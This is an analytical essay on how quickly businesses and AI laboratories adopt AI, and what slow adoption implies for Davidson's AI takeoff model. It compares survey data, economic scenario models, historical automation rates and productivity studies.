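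The economist Ben Golub, the other reviewer, praises GATE's treatment of technical progress and recommends publication. His main reservation is that GATE uses a single fixed number for how far human and AI work depend on each other, a relationship he expects to change. For example, AI might first do routine work that makes experienced staff more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. He also suggests adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which the planner's ideal choices leave out.

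Economists disagree widely about how much the tasks that still need humans limit the gains from automating other tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites work by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Growth in such a model is slow because these bottlenecks are strong, so it could be slow even if firms adopted every new system immediately.

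### Models that include diffusion

Epoch AI does not appear to have added diffusion to a growth model since. The economics research it lists for May to October 2026 includes surveys of AI use and estimates of computing capacity. The closest theoretical piece is a July report on AI research by Phil Trammell, who argues that progress may be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide their work and combine the results. That would limit the benefit a laboratory gets from capable AI, even if the laboratory started using it immediately.

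Unlike GATE, the Anthropic Institute's model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) separates the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects from the diffusion share, which is how often people actually use AI when those tasks come up. If AI can help to review contracts but lawyers use it for one contract in ten, the diffusion share for that task is 10%. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all work done with AI.

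| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI affects | Diffusion share | Work done with AI | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 32% higher |

For mid-2026, they set the two numbers at 14% and 10%, so AI is involved in about 1.4% of work. If the diffusion share stayed at 10% in the extreme scenario, AI would do 5% of work in 2030 instead of 30%. The direct productivity gain would be a sixth as large by the model's approximate formula.

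Korinek and colleagues assume the diffusion shares for 2030, so their model can't predict how long adoption will take. They also assume a path for AI's abilities that higher output does not speed up. The model can therefore show how slow adoption reduces AI's effect on the economy, but not how it would slow AI development, which is the harder question for Davidson's feedback loop.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) also includes a fixed lag, between the leading economies and the rest. The same lag produces a larger output gap when growth is faster. A country ten years behind has about 18% less output than the leader if both grow at 2% a year, but 84% less if both grow at 20%. In the central scenario of the accompanying Coefficient Giving post, delayed adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

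## How long adoption takes, on the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Davidson's main reply to the objection was that lags in AI research should be short, even if they are long in the rest of the economy. The two lags therefore need separate estimates. Government statisticians now regularly survey businesses on their use of AI, but most figures on AI use inside AI laboratories come from the laboratories themselves.

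### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes a further change in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explain that this used to be called AI.

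Census figures on AI use are comparable only when businesses were asked the same question. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, reproduces the figures since the question was broadened. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, just before the latest rewording, and was 25.0% four weeks later. Growth sped up, from 2.2 percentage points in the first 24 weeks to 5.1 in the next 22. At the average pace for the whole period, half of American businesses would be using AI about three years after October 2026, or about two years after at the faster pace.

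Businesses have predicted their own AI use fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched those plans.

Other surveys give very different levels. AI use among UK businesses doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). The latest wave of the government's research, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses. In the European Union, use rose from 13.5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026)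 surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found a much higher rate. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the Census figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from the finance company Ramp.

| Who | Period | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employers (Census Bureau) | October 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
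| UK businesses (government survey) | January–April 2026 | Use of AI by the business | 32% |
| EU businesses with 10 or more employees (Eurostat) | 2025 | Use of AI technologies | 20% |
| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025–January 2026 | Current use, according to an executive | 69% |
| US businesses in Ramp's records | September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 56% |
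| Organisations in 97 countries (McKinsey) | May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes such disagreements mostly to measurement. The samples differ too. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's data cover only its own customers' payments. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing the Ramp figure as more than half of "all businesses".

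The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American business, which is small. Willison calculates from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October 2026, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine. The share of workers who have encountered AI on the job is therefore considerably higher than the share of businesses that use it.

### How much they use it for

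The Census Bureau counts a business as an AI user even if one employee just uses a chatbot to edit a sales letter. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it added survey questions about how extensively firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10%. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and two thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Among firms that had replaced some human tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

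Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Around nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Tabarrok cites similar answers from the Census survey, in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

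Some of this restraint is not deployment lag in Davidson's sense, because AI can "readily" do a task only if adapting the work to it would be profitable, and often it isn't. Stackpole's *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* describes an older study of computer vision by researchers at MIT, IBM and the Productivity Institute. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save about $14,000 a year, but building and maintaining one would have cost far more. Across the economy, the study found that only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks went to work that was worth automating at the prices of the time. Bakeries can now rent general-purpose models, which changes the calculation, but we still can't tell from a survey of AI use whether a firm is slow to adopt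 AI or has correctly decided that it isn't worthwhile.

### Use compared with ability

AI's abilities grew much faster than its use. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its latest model. Over roughly the same year, the share of American businesses using AI rose by less than half.

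The difference between 41% and 25% doesn't measure the lag, because one is a share of projects and the other a share of firms. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over because they come with a written brief and the necessary files, while an employee's work often depends on years of knowing the customers and the company's unusual practices. Completing 41% of these projects successfully therefore doesn't mean AI could readily do 41% of cognitive work.

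AI agents could complete almost none of these projects in autumn 2025, so a firm that wasn't handing whole projects to them then wasn't lagging behind what they could do. Most of their ability to complete such projects is less than about a year old, so nobody can yet have observed a three-year lag in using it.

Abilities that AI has had for longer give better evidence of the lag. Chatbots could draft and edit ordinary business text by 2023, and Bonney and colleagues found that writing is still the most common use of generative AI. Yet only a quarter of American businesses were using AI at all in autumn 2026. Some of the others have little to write, but for simple office tasks the lag at many small firms is probably already more than three years. It might be shorter for agents that can do a whole project, since they would be worth more to a firm and would need less help from its staff.

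### The historical rate of automation

Past automation offers a longer record. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that about 2% of the tasks still done by people in the United States have been automated each year since 1950. At that rate, the share of tasks left to people after t years is

share left = starting share × 0.98ᵗ.

Raising the automated share from 20% to 50% means cutting the human share from 80% to 50%, which takes about 23 years. Going from 20% to 90% would take about 103 years, and the automated share would never quite reach 100%. In Davidson's simulation, the share that AI could automate rises from 20% to 100% in a median of 2.9 years.

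Jones and Tonetti based the estimate on judgments by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, according to their slides for a January 2026 talk. They asked it to act as a specialist historian of each industry, and it listed 150 tasks that the industry needs and judged which ones machines were doing in various years. They call this measurement "heroic" and warn at the start of the paper that their numbers are likely to change when they improve it. They also tested how halving the rate would affect their account of past growth. At the halved rate of 1% a year, going from 20% to 50% would take 47 years.

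The average also varied by industry, from 1.6% a year in retail to 3.2% in software and 4.2% in computers and electronics. At the software rate, the same step takes about 14 years.

These figures combine the time needed to invent a machine with the time needed to adopt it. A farm couldn't replace its horses with a tractor until somebody had built a good enough one, and Davidson's question is only about what happens afterwards. The model that Jones and Tonetti fit to the data has no deployment lag. Its firms switch a task from people to machines as soon as the two cost the same, so automation in the model is slow because machines take time to become good and cheap enough.

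The rate is therefore weak evidence about lag, though it does show that a jump from 20% to 50% in a few years would be far outside historical experience. AI might cause such a jump because, unlike a tractor, one system can learn many kinds of work. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, objects to Jones's forecasts partly for this reason and predicts much earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti also project that automation will speed up, but they expect bottlenecks to keep holding back output.

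Those bottlenecks need not delay the dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that breaking one essential link in a chain can do great damage, so someone could attack the financial system with an AI that is superhuman only at software.

### AI use inside the laboratories

The business surveys give Davidson's reply some indirect support. In spring 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector were using AI, about twice the national rate, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a rate between 50% and 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. These sectors do the work closest to AI research. Manufacturing lags, and production and sourcing are among the functions where firms are least likely to use AI. This fits the suspicion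 that chip factories will adopt AI more slowly than the people who write algorithms.

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported using its model, Claude, in about 60% of their work, roughly double the share a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic told *Fortune* that AI was writing 70% to 90% of the company's code.

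Laboratory staff seem to start using a new model almost immediately. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that included productivity estimates from 16 employees who had used the model before any customer did. Their estimates ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain, with a median of 100%.

But wide use doesn't necessarily speed up progress much. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast. The whole job then takes 68% as long as before, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher would be only 1.7 times as fast, and experiments would still have to wait for chips. In Davidson's equation, f is the share of research that has been automated, so it may be far below 90% in a laboratory where AI writes 90% of the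 code.

People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the evaluation group METR had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with a wide margin of error. METR thought this probably understated the benefit, because some programmers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Both trials predate the agents of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how reliable self-reports are than of the current speed-up.

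On this evidence, Davidson was probably right that laboratories would start using their own systems quickly. If the remaining delays are a few months, his best-guess takeoff should be much closer to the 5 years of the full simulation than to the 14 years without AI's help. How much AI use on this scale speeds up research is much less certain. It depends on how much of the work AI can do well and how much has to wait for people or chips.

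### Davidson's later work on software feedback loops

Davidson has since studied these loops at Forethought, a research organisation. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden start their model when a developer deploys AI that can fully automate AI research, so the model excludes any lag between having such a system and deploying it. They think there is about a 60% chance that, after deployment, better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into less than one.

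In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson returns to the months-long wait for new training runs and concludes that it would slow the explosion without preventing it, because developers could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. This partly answers his 2023 reviewer but covers only a technical delay. A laboratory also has to check that a new system is safe and decide how much to trust its research, and more efficient algorithms don't automatically speed up either.

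### Slow organisations or missing abilities

One of the two main explanations for why businesses still use AI so little is that people and organisations change slowly, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors. Writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities.

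In a December 2025 essay on AI progress, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people invoke slow diffusion to explain away what AI still can't do, above all learn on the job as a person does. He argues that an AI that matched a human employee would be easier to bring into a company than a human, since it could read all of the company's documents in minutes. Companies hire people constantly, despite the cost and the risk of choosing badly, so he expects they would rush to hire such an AI.

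The objection's strength depends on which explanation is right. If Patel is right, AI is little used mostly because it can't yet readily do the work, not because deployment lags behind capability. The lag might then be short once AI can do the work, and Davidson would have had good reason to infer from AI's low revenue that it could do little. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could become able to do most cognitive work many years before it is used for most of it.

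If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms with access to the same AI will differ widely in how they use it, and use will keep spreading for years even if the models stop improving. Patel's view implies that use should instead level off if the models stop improving, and surge when models gain the abilities they now lack.

The differences between firms support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Large firms use AI about twice as often as small ones, and use in Cyprus was less than half the EU average in 2025. Yotzov and colleagues found lower use at older firms and at firms with older directors. These firms can mostly buy the same models, so the models' limits can't explain the whole gap, although some firms' work suits AI better.

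The shallow use among adopters fits Patel's view better. If reluctance to start were the main obstacle, firms that had already started should show large effects, but most show none. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that reorganising a firm takes years after it buys the software. The faster growth in the Census figures after May 2026 could be a response to better agents, but adoption of a new technology commonly speeds up after a slow start even when the technology stays the same, so the figures don't settle the matter either.

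A better test would follow firms with few organisational obstacles, such as new companies built around AI, and see whether they can replace whole jobs. The AI laboratories come close to this, since their staff know the models well and have strong reasons to use them. None of the 16 employees Anthropic asked about Claude Opus 4.6 thought that better tools could make it able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. This suggests that missing abilities were still a serious limit at that point, even where adoption was easy. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen a long way since, so if Patel is right, use of AI for whole projects should grow very quickly in 2027.
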